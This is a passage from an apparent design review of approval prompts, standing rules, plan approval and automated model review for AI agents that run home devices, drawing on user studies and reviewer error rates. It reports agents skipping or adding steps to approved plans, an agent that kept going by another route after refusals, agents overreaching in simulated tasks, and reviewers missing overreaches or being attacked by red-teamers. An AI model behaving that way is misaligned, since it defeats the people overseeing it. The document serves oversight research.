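| Turn on the hall light | Trivial | Agent's inference | Anyone or no one | Run freely |
| Lower the thermostat slightly | Minor and reversible | Agent's inference | Anyone or no one | Run with notice |
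| Start the heater | Serious and irreversible | Explicit request | Adult in the room | Run with notice |
| Start the heater | Serious and irreversible | Agent's inference | Adult awake at home | Ask |
| Unlock the front door | Serious and irreversible | Explicit request | Adult who can be identified | Ask for proof of identity |
| Start the heater | Serious and irreversible | Any | Everyone asleep or out | Never run |

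### When a prompt pays

A prompt is worthwhile only if the answer is likely enough to change what happens. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an early rule of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then chose to act, ask or do nothing, whichever had the highest expected value. Asking was best only between two threshold probabilities. The program did nothing below the lower threshold and acted without asking above the upper one. The thresholds could shift with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action was more disruptive if the user was deep in another task, so the probability had to be higher before the program acted.

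Horvitz's rule judges each question separately, but each prompt also affects how carefully people read the others. With that effect included, a prompt is worth adding when

*e* × *r* × *L* > *k* + *d* × *H*

The left side is the harm that the new prompt prevents, which is the chance that the command is harmful (*e*) times the catch rate (*r*) times the loss if a harmful command runs (*L*). On the right, *k* is the harm from interrupting someone, and *d* × *H* is the harm from making the household's other prompts less effective. Here, *d* is the amount by which the new prompt lowers the catch rate of those other prompts, and *H* is the household's expected daily loss if people approved all of those other requests.

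The rule follows from comparing a day without the new prompt to a day with it. Without it, the existing prompts prevent a loss of *r*₀ × *H*, where *r*₀ is the old catch rate. With it, all the prompts prevent a loss of *r* × (*H* + *e* × *L*), at an extra cost of *k*. The new prompt is worth adding when *e* × *r* × *L* exceeds *k* + *d* × *H*, where *d* is *r*₀ − *r*. This assumes that people are equally good at catching harmful requests from every device and never refuse an action they wanted.

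### Sixty actions a day

Suppose the agent in the example household takes 60 actions a day, and one in 500 goes wrong, regardless of the device. Two of the 60 are dangerous, such as starting the heater and unlocking the door. A mistake with one of these costs $500 on average, because most do no damage but a few cause a fire or a burglary. Another 18 actions, such as changing the thermostat, cost $5 each time they go wrong, and the remaining 40 cost 10 cents each time.

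Each interruption costs 5 cents in time and annoyance. With *n* prompts a day, the catch rate is 0.65 × 0.975ⁿ, so each extra daily prompt lowers it by 2.5% of its previous value. All these inputs are invented, but the resulting catch rates fall within the range measured in experiments with agents.

| Policy | Catch rate | Harm prevented per day | Cost of interruptions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
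| Prompt for all 60 actions | 14% | $0.31 | $3.00 | −$2.69 |
| Prompt for 20 actions | 39% | $0.85 | $1.00 | −$0.15 |
| Prompt for the two dangerous actions | 62% | $1.24 | $0.10 | $1.14 |

Prompting for everything prevents the least harm, even without counting the time the household spends on prompts, because the adults catch a smaller share of harmful requests for the two dangerous actions. The agent makes such a request about once every 250 days. The adults approve one about every 291 days when they get 60 prompts a day, and about every 654 days when they get two.

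The formula also shows whether to add a third prompt. Adding one would lower the catch rate from 61.8% to 60.2%, which would make the prompts on the heater and the lock worth about 3 cents a day less. The interruption costs another 5 cents, so the third prompt is worth adding only if a harmful command would cost at least $67 on average. Ignoring the effect on the other prompts would put the threshold at $41.

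Prompting for 20 actions would be better than prompting for two if mistakes among the 18 middling actions cost more than about $96 each, instead of $5. Few designers will know these amounts precisely, but rough estimates are often enough to rank actions. In this example, the expected loss from a dangerous action is 100 times that from a thermostat change.

Even with two prompts a day, the adults approve 38% of the harmful requests they see. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to act correctly about one time in ten, or at best one in a hundred if the designers take exceptional care. Those operators have training and defined procedures, so it would be optimistic to assume that a resident looking at a phone will catch 90% of harmful requests.

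### How often to check in during a long task

When one request leads to many steps, the designer must also decide when to interrupt. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as travel booking. Seven disliked checking only at the end. If the result was wrong, they usually had to go back through the history to find the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redid the rest.

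The researchers built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the total time a user can expect to spend on a task. It balances the time each check takes against the time wasted when a mistake is found late. Its inputs are the chance that each step is correct and the time needed to check a result, inspect an earlier step and redo a step. The model works backwards from the end of the task and assumes that one uncorrected mistake spoils every later step. At 91% reliability per step, only 32% of 12-step tasks are completed correctly, so a check partway through can save time. In simulations of a 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, but only one at the end when it was 99%.

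In a test of the model, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They shortened the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

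These results are weak evidence about fatigue. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The model also assumes that anyone who checks will notice a mistake, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials.

A larger problem for home devices is that the model accounts only for time. If one command in 500 is wrong, the model would probably place the first prompt after the whole bedtime routine, when the heater would already be on. Zhou and colleagues propose that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

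### Why some actions belong in "never"

A ban prevents all the harm from an action but also blocks every such command the household wanted. With the inputs above and two prompts a day, an unlock request that requires approval has an expected loss of 38 cents, plus 5 cents for the interruption. A ban is therefore better only if a legitimate unlock by the agent is worth less than about 43 cents to the household. It may well be worth less than that to an adult standing in the hall. If a harmful unlock cost $10,000 on average instead of $500, the break-even value would rise to nearly $8.

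When someone might attack the agent, a household's usual rate of catching bad requests is probably too optimistic and makes the case for a ban look weaker than it is. A stranger who can influence what the agent reads may try repeatedly, or wait until a delivery is due and a request to unlock the door looks plausible. This is a good argument for Google's ban on unlocking through Home MCP.

A system can forbid an agent to take an action but still let the user take it. Anthropic designed Claude Code's automated review never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave the automated review mode or run the command themselves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking prohibitions first, then permissions, and asking a person only about the remaining actions, so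 that a careless "always allow" cannot override a prohibition.

A ban burdens some people more than others. A resident who cannot easily reach the door or turn a key may rely on an agent to let in a carer. Someone locked out on a cold night would also value an unlock at far more than 43 cents. Public evidence on how bans affect these people is hard to find. Some may use a riskier workaround, such as leaving the door unlocked all day.

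If a ban on an agent action makes life difficult for a resident, designers can reduce that difficulty by keeping a way to do it without the agent that the resident can use. Depending on the person, this might be a large button by the bed, a voice command with a PIN, or an access code for the carer. If no such alternative exists, requiring proof of identity is probably better than a ban for that household. But this exception also gives an attacker a way to try again, so it should not be the default.

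Banning one command may not prevent the outcome. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. A home agent that cannot unlock the front door might open the garage instead, or trigger an automation that unlocks the door. A ban meant to prevent entry has to cover every command that could allow it.

### Tiers that cautious vendors inflate

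A manufacturer may get the blame if its heater turns on without asking and starts a fire, but an unnecessary prompt does the manufacturer almost no harm. It therefore has a reason to rate its devices' actions as more serious than they are. Something similar has happened with industrial alarms. The Energy Institute cites guidance that 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, but the actual shares it lists are 25%, 40% and 35%. This makes the high-priority label much less informative to an operator than it should be.

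People who classify agents' actions may also lean toward caution. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools that agents can use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Sufi approved most of these ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so they don't establish which version was right, but they show that two defensible readings of the same rules can easily produce different ratings.

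A platform that receives prompts from every device is better placed than any one vendor to limit prompt inflation. It could give each device a small allowance of actions that trigger a prompt, so that a vendor who wants to add one has to remove another. A heater would need a larger allowance than a lamp, and vendors would presumably argue about how large each allowance should be.

### Commands whose risk depends on circumstances

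The same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. In Anthropic's example, uploading code is routine if the destination is the team's private store but a leak if the destination is public. Its automated review therefore checks the destination before the upload runs. Similarly, a heater that starts at seven in the evening with an adult in the room poses much less risk than one that starts at one in the morning next to a pile of laundry. A motion sensor can help the system tell these cases apart, but it will not detect the laundry.

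More detailed tiers capture more of these differences, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that very fine categories make the classifier a burden to maintain, while coarse ones block safe actions. Detailed tiers may also surprise users. Some participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few checks, even though agents often got it wrong.

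Some systems could learn each household's tiers from its past answers, but this is risky because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with a task rather than growing trust. A system that stopped asking about the heater after 50 quick approvals would remove the prompt just when people had stopped reading it.

### Harmless steps that add up

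Suppose an agent closes the windows to save heat, switches off a noisy extractor fan, and lights a gas fire. Each command may be reasonable, but together they could let carbon monoxide build up. A system that assigns a tier to each command separately doesn't account for this combined risk, so it could allow all three.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm agents do, reserves its top level for chains of two or more consequential actions that become more severe at each step. That definition fits an agent that copies data and then deletes the original. It would not cover the gas fire if no step counted as consequential on its own.

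Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval, once an agent has read any data, for any action that could send data to an unapproved destination. They applied it to recordings of agents at work, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have prompted the user in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on each action alone. Across 1,209 recordings without an attack, the simpler rule would have produced 1,895 prompts, and theirs only nine more.

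The improvement came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. Without that assumption, the rule also found only 18. All the recordings came from one older AI model. Nobody answered the additional prompts, so the test does not show how many attacks people would have stopped.

For a home, the equivalent is a rule about the combined state of the devices. Before lighting the gas fire, the system could check whether a window is open or the fan is running, regardless of which agent or resident last changed them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing combinations of agents as a whole system, because together they may be able to do things that none can do alone. In a home with separate agents for heating and ventilation, testing each agent separately would not reveal the danger from the gas fire.

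## Replacing single approvals with plans, standing rules or automated review

Even well-chosen prompts each cover only one command. A designer can instead have the user approve a whole plan at once, let the household write standing rules, or hand the decisions to automated review. In the example household, a request to get the house ready for bed leads to six commands, from locking the front door to switching off the lights, so approving each one separately would take six prompts.

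### What agent products offer

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen products asked for approval while the agent worked, 14 let users write rules, and 16 let them set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may use. By their count, no product relied on a model to judge whether each action matched the user's request, but OpenAI released automated review for Codex, its coding agent, that same month.

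In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare designs by user effort and protection, and find none that combines low effort with strong protection. They rate approving every action as strong protection because nothing sensitive runs without the user's approval, but low catch rates in experiments suggest that it is weaker in practice. Written rules can protect well if software enforces them exactly, but most people cannot write in formal rule languages. Products therefore accept plain-language instructions that the agent interprets, which they describe as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Review by a model takes no effort from the user. Plan approval, which is not a separate category in the survey, saves effort because one approval covers many actions, and its protection depends on whether anything makes the agent follow the plan.

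The settings in these products can also mislead users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that most offered either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely control. Claude's chatbot was set to "Needs approval" but still created an email draft without asking. A resident who chose that setting for a heater would reasonably expect a prompt every time.

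### Approving a plan

Plan approval for the bedtime request could work like this:

1. The agent checks the state of the devices without changing anything.
2. It lists the commands it intends to send, such as "Thermostat: from 20 to 17 degrees".
3. An adult approves the list or asks for changes.
4. The agent sends the commands, and asks again if it wants to do anything else.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a similar design for an agent that uses a web browser. In the older version of its side panel, the user sees which websites the agent will visit and the approach it will take, then chooses "Approve plan" or "Make changes". The agent still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer panel has no plan to approve and uses automated review by default.

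Users can spot mistakes in a plan that they would miss in single prompts. If the agent leaves out the garage, no prompt about it appears, but an adult reading a list of five commands may notice the omission. Coding-agent users do reject plans far more often than single requests.

But some people barely read plans. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or going straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could inspect or reverse the result later. Accepting a plan on that basis is reasonable for a thermostat but not for a front door. One interviewee said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

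Felder and colleagues then built a tool that displays the assumptions behind a plan and the evidence for each one. Sixteen developers used it for one task and an agent's ordinary plan mode for another. With the tool, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to test it. They felt more in control but spent longer reviewing. The tasks were ordinary feature requests, so the study does not show whether people would catch a dangerous step. In a home, such a tool might display the assumption "Everyone is in, because all the phones are on the Wi-Fi". A parent who knows a teenager went out without a phone could correct it before the agent locks the door.

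### When the agent departs from the plan

Approving a plan does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of a coding agent using four AI models. The agent's standard instructions included a four-part plan to find the fault, reproduce it, fix it and check the fix. Nothing enforced the plan, and the models skipped, reordered and added steps to varying degrees. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually skipped reproducing the fault.

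Liu and colleagues score how well a run follows its plan as

*C* = (*coverage* × *order* × *fidelity*)^(1/3)

*Coverage* is the share of planned steps that happen, and *order* is the share that happen in the right sequence. *Fidelity* is the number of planned steps divided by the number of different steps that were planned or taken, so it falls when the agent adds a step. Suppose the agent carries out the six-step bedtime plan in order, but leaves the heater on and starts the dishwasher. Coverage and order are each 5/6 and fidelity is 6/7, which gives a score of 0.84. The score would be the same if the agent had left on a hall light instead of the heater, so a designer needs to know which step the agent missed as well as the score.

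Scores were 13% lower on average on a harder set of tasks. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) also found more drift on complex problems that required longer runs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. Drift may be rarer in a six-command bedtime routine, which is much shorter than a software repair, and the models they tested are no longer current.

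A more dependable remedy is to have software enforce the plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments. Before it starts, a person sees a panel listing the samples it may use, its goal, its method and a limit on the number of injections. Once the person approves, software checks every instruction against those limits instead of asking again. In a home, the approved plan could become a temporary list of permitted commands and values. The list might allow setting the thermostat no lower than 17 degrees and turning the heater off but not on. Running the dishwasher would need a new approval because it isn't on the list.

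These checks block added steps but do not detect skipped ones, so the system should also report any planned step that did not happen. They also do not detect changes in circumstances since the approval. For example, someone may have just taken out the trash and be about to get locked out. The assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let users approve or correct each step of a plan as it ran. This lets them notice such changes, but it brings back the six prompts.

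### Letting the household write the rules

With standing rules, a resident makes most of the decisions before the bedtime request. The resident might allow the agent to lock doors, close the garage and switch things off, but require it to ask before changing the heating. Software then matches each command in the request to a rule, runs five of them at once and shows a prompt only for the thermostat.

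Yan tested whether such rules protect people better than other designs. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven were part of the tasks they had given it, and the other seven were overreaches, such as reading their bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model let eight of the wanted actions run and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven overreaches. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five of the wanted actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

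| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaches blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on decisions and rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The comparison also provides little evidence about reviewers that block actions themselves, because the model in this study only controlled when users were prompted.

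The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants, who set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". There were 245 overreaches across the 35 participants. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreaches that went ahead.

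People with rules approved 67% of the overreaches they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. This may be partly because those who most disliked an action had chosen "never" and so did not see the prompt. But that cannot explain why the group with rules blocked less overall, since its 40% blocking rate in the table includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected, though the study cannot show this. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

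In most categories, a "never" rule would have blocked actions people wanted. Choosing it for all four would have blocked every overreach but also six of the 11 wanted actions. In the private information category, both actions were overreaches, yet only ten of the 35 people chose "never" for it, while 23 chose "ask". That was understandable, since they did not know which actions would come up. But when "ask" rules later prompted people about 56 overreaches they had earlier said an assistant should never do, they approved 24.

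The study covered a single simulated day with no real losses. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the 94 people from the original sample.

For a home, the study suggests defining categories so that one answer suits nearly every case. A single rule for "the front door" may lead users to choose "ask" because it covers both locking and unlocking. With separate rules, they can easily allow one and forbid the other.

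The software also has to put each command in the right category. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It judged what a tool can do in general and did not look at the details of each command. That would not work for Home Assistant's "Call action", which operates both lights and locks, so a home system has to check which device each command names and what the command would do.

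### Narrower rules and predicted choices

People may be more willing to commit to a rule if it is narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, whose prompts let users choose between narrower and broader rules. ConLeash describes each action by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. If an agent asks to search for a file, the user can permit searches of one folder instead of the whole computer. Later actions within that limit run without a prompt, and actions beyond it trigger a new one. Users can also set prohibitions that no later permission overrides.

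At bedtime, the first prompt about the thermostat could offer "just this once" or "between 9pm and midnight, down to 17 degrees". If the adult chose the second option, the same command would run without a prompt the next night, but a command to set 12 degrees would still trigger one.

In a 16-person study, participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when ConLeash limited their scope as when each permission covered a whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. This fits the idea that the broad categories in Yan's study encouraged people to choose "ask". But the sample was small, and granting lasting permissions more often is an improvement only if they are the right ones.

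Li and colleagues also tested the software on 984 recorded sequences of agent actions. It let 98.3% of the harmless actions run and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had permitted. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such actions. In many of these cases, the software only asks the user about the action it catches, so the protection still depends on the user's answer.

A system could instead try to predict the person's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether an assistant should share their data in various imagined situations. They predicted each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions and fell to 66.9% when the system had no history for the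 person.

If the 85.1% figure applied to each of the six bedtime commands and errors were independent, the system would get all six right on only 38% of nights. Most of the errors would be trivial, but an average accuracy does not rule out a mistake with the heater. The study also covered only data sharing, not physical actions.

Predictions, like tiers learned from past answers, can copy people's mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access or too little. The rule writers in Yan's study approved two-thirds of the overreaches they were asked about, so a system that learned from their choices could make the same mistakes. One choice may also be a poor guide to the next. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab built the Janus framework to compare six designs for permission assistants, one of which turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that,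 in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. Wang and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, in which a model drafts rules for the person to edit.

### How automated review works

With automated review, the agent proposes each bedtime command, and simple rules let trivial ones, such as turning off the lights, run immediately. A separate model compares the rest with what the adult asked for and approves or blocks each one. If it blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the adult.

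In Claude Code, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the material the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. The reviewer first runs a quick check that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the longer review reduced this to 0.4%.

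OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives its reviewer more information, including the agent's progress updates and the results of earlier actions. The reviewer can also run read-only checks for missing facts, but it rarely does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the reduction in prompts with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits that needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three, so the user got three prompts instead of 720.

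Both systems stop the agent from continuing unattended after repeated refusals. Claude Code returns to asking the person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if it is running without a screen for asking. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A home system should not copy this unchanged, because stopping halfway through the bedtime routine could leave the lights off and the garage open. After refusing one command, it should still let the agent lock the door.

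### How often reviewers get it wrong

Published error rates for automated review vary widely with the test. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarizes the trial with the highest rates, which tested Claude Code's reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests. The reviewer missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the request and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones.

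| Test | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overreaches and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | not tested |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented overreaches and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ambiguous requests, as reported by besthub.dev | 81% | 19.8% |

The trial with ambiguous requests used an early version of the reviewer and deliberately difficult scenarios, so 81% is not an everyday rate, but it does point to a real weakness. Anthropic examined its own reviewer's misses and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

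"Get the house ready for bed" is just as vague. An agent could cite it to justify switching off almost anything, including a fan that someone needs to keep running. But an imperfect reviewer can do better than a tired person, and it did so by a wide margin in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

### What a reviewer would need to know about a home

Reviewers make better decisions when they have information about what an action will affect. Anthropic hired an outside company, Apollo Research, to attack its automated reviewer, then reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

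The equivalent facts about a home are harder to obtain. Each of the six bedtime commands looks harmless and matches the request, yet any of them could be a mistake:

| Command | What could make it wrong | Where the system might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door | Someone is outside without a key | Phone locations, doorbell camera |
| Close the garage | A car is running inside | Carbon monoxide sensor |
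| Turn down the thermostat | A baby or a sick person needs the warmth | Only from the household |
| Switch off the oven | Food is cooking overnight, or it is the Sabbath | Oven timer and mode |
| Switch off the space heater | It is keeping pipes from freezing | Room and outdoor temperatures |
| Switch off the lights | Someone is on the stairs | Motion sensor |

Sensors can supply only some of this information. A connected stove may report that a burner is on, but not whether the pan has boiled dry or someone has left a plastic cutting board on top. A motion sensor that has detected nothing for an hour cannot distinguish an empty house from one where everyone is asleep. The reviewer therefore has to treat conditions as unknown when a reading is missing or old, instead of assuming they are safe.

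A more capable model would not solve this. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on facts about the user that appear nowhere in the request, and no model can infer what it has no evidence for. One practitioner likewise told Felder and colleagues that some project constraints existed only "in someone's head". A home reviewer therefore needs to be able to ask a person for important missing facts, as well as to allow or block actions. Asking "Is anyone still out?" is also more useful than asking "Lock the front door?", because the adult then knows what to check.

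The reviewer also needs a safe way to receive sensor readings. Claude Code's reviewer does not receive anything the agent has read, which protects it from planted instructions, but in a home this would also hide the state of the oven. A home platform could send readings straight to the reviewer in fixed fields, such as "oven on, 90 degrees, six hours left". Messages and calendar entries need more caution because people outside the household can write them.

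Information about who is at home is sensitive too, since a record of it would show a burglar when the house is usually empty. To limit that risk, the platform could share only the fact needed, such as whether an adult is awake, and keep the location and motion data inside the home.

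## Writing a prompt that people read

Even with good standing rules and automated review, some questions, such as whether there is laundry next to the heater, need an answer from a person in the house. Researchers have tried many ways to get people to read prompts, mostly on computer screens. The more successful designs either made it hard to say yes without looking at the important words or made it easy to say no.

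### Making people handle the important words

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested designs that draw attention to the most important line of a prompt. In most of them, the "yes" button does not work until the person interacts with that line or a few seconds pass, but the "no" button always works immediately.

The researchers hired people online to review three games websites, and secretly ran one of the sites themselves. That site displayed what looked like a Windows request to install software. The request named the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. In all, 2,277 people each saw one of 12 designs. The table shows how many did not install the software for four of the designs. Each figure is based on 84 to 101 people.

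| Design | Refused "Miicr0s0ft" | Refused Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 39% | 37% |
| Slide the pointer across the name | 64% | 44% |
| Watch a highlight move to the name and wait five seconds | 69% | 40% |
| Retype the name | 68% | 40% |

With the ordinary prompt, people refused the fake publisher only slightly more often than the real one. Making people wait or retype raised refusals of the fake publisher by about 30 percentage points, but raised refusals of the real one by only three. The improvement from sliding alone was not statistically significant.

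Some people read the name and installed the software anyway. Of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" to install it, 31 did so, and 23 of those later picked the misspelled name from a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the error but still installed the software often said their antivirus program would protect them. A prompt therefore has to draw attention to a fact and explain why it matters.

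A longer wait did not seem to help people tell harmless requests from risky ones. In a second experiment, a game asked for access to either a harmless website cookie or every file on the computer. With a five-second wait, 36% of participants allowed the cookie and 27% allowed access to every file. With a ten-second wait, the figures were 24% and 19%. Both rates fell by a similar proportion, but each group had fewer than 40 people.

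### Whether the effect survives repetition

In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people repeatedly answer "yes" to the same box for two and a half minutes. Then a line of text in the box, which had only shown a count of the boxes, changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. At most 20% of people who saw ordinary or brightly colored boxes followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Between 44% and 74% did so with designs that held back the "yes" button, with retyping the most effective and a five-second wait at about 59%.

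A 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues), varied the number of boxes people saw before the change. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of that study with 570 people. The table shows the share who noticed the new instruction the first time.

| Boxes seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Sliding, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Sliding, 2019 |
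|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In 2014, sliding and retyping seemed to resist habituation. In the 2019 replication, sliding still did more than twice as well as the ordinary box after 20 exposures but had lost 18 points, so it probably slows habituation without preventing it. People also got faster at it, with the median time to answer falling from 32 seconds for the first box to about five by the twentieth. A practiced slide could become as automatic as a tap. The sessions lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence of what would happen over a winter of heater prompts.

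Busse and colleagues also ran a version in which participants lost a bonus of up to 50 cents if they wrongly answered "yes". The risk of losing money lowered the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. Real consequences at home may have a similar effect, but most careless approvals there do no visible harm, so people seldom get such immediate feedback.

### Making the safe choice prominent

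Google ran two field experiments on Chrome's SSL warning. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, reports responses to 130,754 warnings in August 2013. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light changed the share of people who clicked through by less than 1.5 percentage points. Requiring an extra click also had little effect, since 98% of people who made the first click made the second. But a copy of Firefox's warning reduced click-throughs from 68% to 56%. The researchers ruled out its picture, styling and extra click as the cause, leaving its wording, layout or default button as possible explanations.

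The following summer, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested a redesign that made the safe choice a bright blue button. To continue to the site, people had to click "Advanced" and then a plain gray link. The share who turned back rose from 31% to 58%. With the new wording in the old layout, only 32% turned back, so nearly all the improvement came from the layout.

After Google released the redesign to all Chrome users, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% about four months later. But most people saw no more than one of these warnings a month, while a household might see a heater prompt every evening.

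A prominent button works even on people who don't read the prompt, because it shows them which answer the designer recommends. For the same reason, it may stop safe actions as readily as unsafe ones. Google could not tell which warnings involved real attacks, so it does not know whether people became better at recognizing attacks.

Suppose the example household gets two prompts a day and one in 500 is harmful. If a prominent "no" stopped an extra 27% of requests regardless of merit, then over 250 days it would stop about 135 actions the household wanted and raise the chance of stopping the one harmful request by 27 percentage points. An adult who wants the heater on would probably find the other button. Even so, this design suits actions where a mistaken refusal does little harm, such as leaving a bedroom cold for ten more minutes. Mistakenly refusing to unlock the door for a carer would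 be much more serious.

### Why clearer wording did so little

The old Chrome warning told people that the server had "presented a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted". The new one warned that attackers might be trying to steal their information, such as passwords or credit cards. The new wording lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested comprehension separately, using 7,537 answers to one-question surveys. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 38% for the old text. The only other answer was that the computer might get malware, so guessing would have done as well as reading the new text. When asked what a hacker could see on a bank's website, only 18%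 chose bank statements, whichever text they saw, and most chose "all of the above".

The researchers had followed the published advice on warnings, but parts of it conflict. A warning is supposed to be short, simple and free of jargon, but also to describe the risk exactly. Two short lines are not enough to explain how an attacker intercepts a connection. Many people already have a wrong idea, such as that every security warning is about viruses, and one sentence is unlikely to change their minds. Outside a survey, many people decide within a couple of seconds, which leaves little time to read an explanation.

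Prompts for household devices should be easier to write than browser warnings. People already know that a heater can set clothes on fire, so a few plain words can convey the danger. Good wording may therefore help more at home than it did in browsers, provided that people read it.

### Asking when the person is not busy

People do even simple tasks worse when they try to do two at once, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues used brain scans and found that a security message in the middle of another task produced less activity in a region involved in recalling facts. When the message came just after the task, activity was about the same as when people had nothing else to do.

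The researchers then paid 856 people to watch and describe an online video. At one of nine moments, a message invited them to run Chrome's tool for removing unwanted software. It stayed on the screen until they answered it or closed the page.

| When the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
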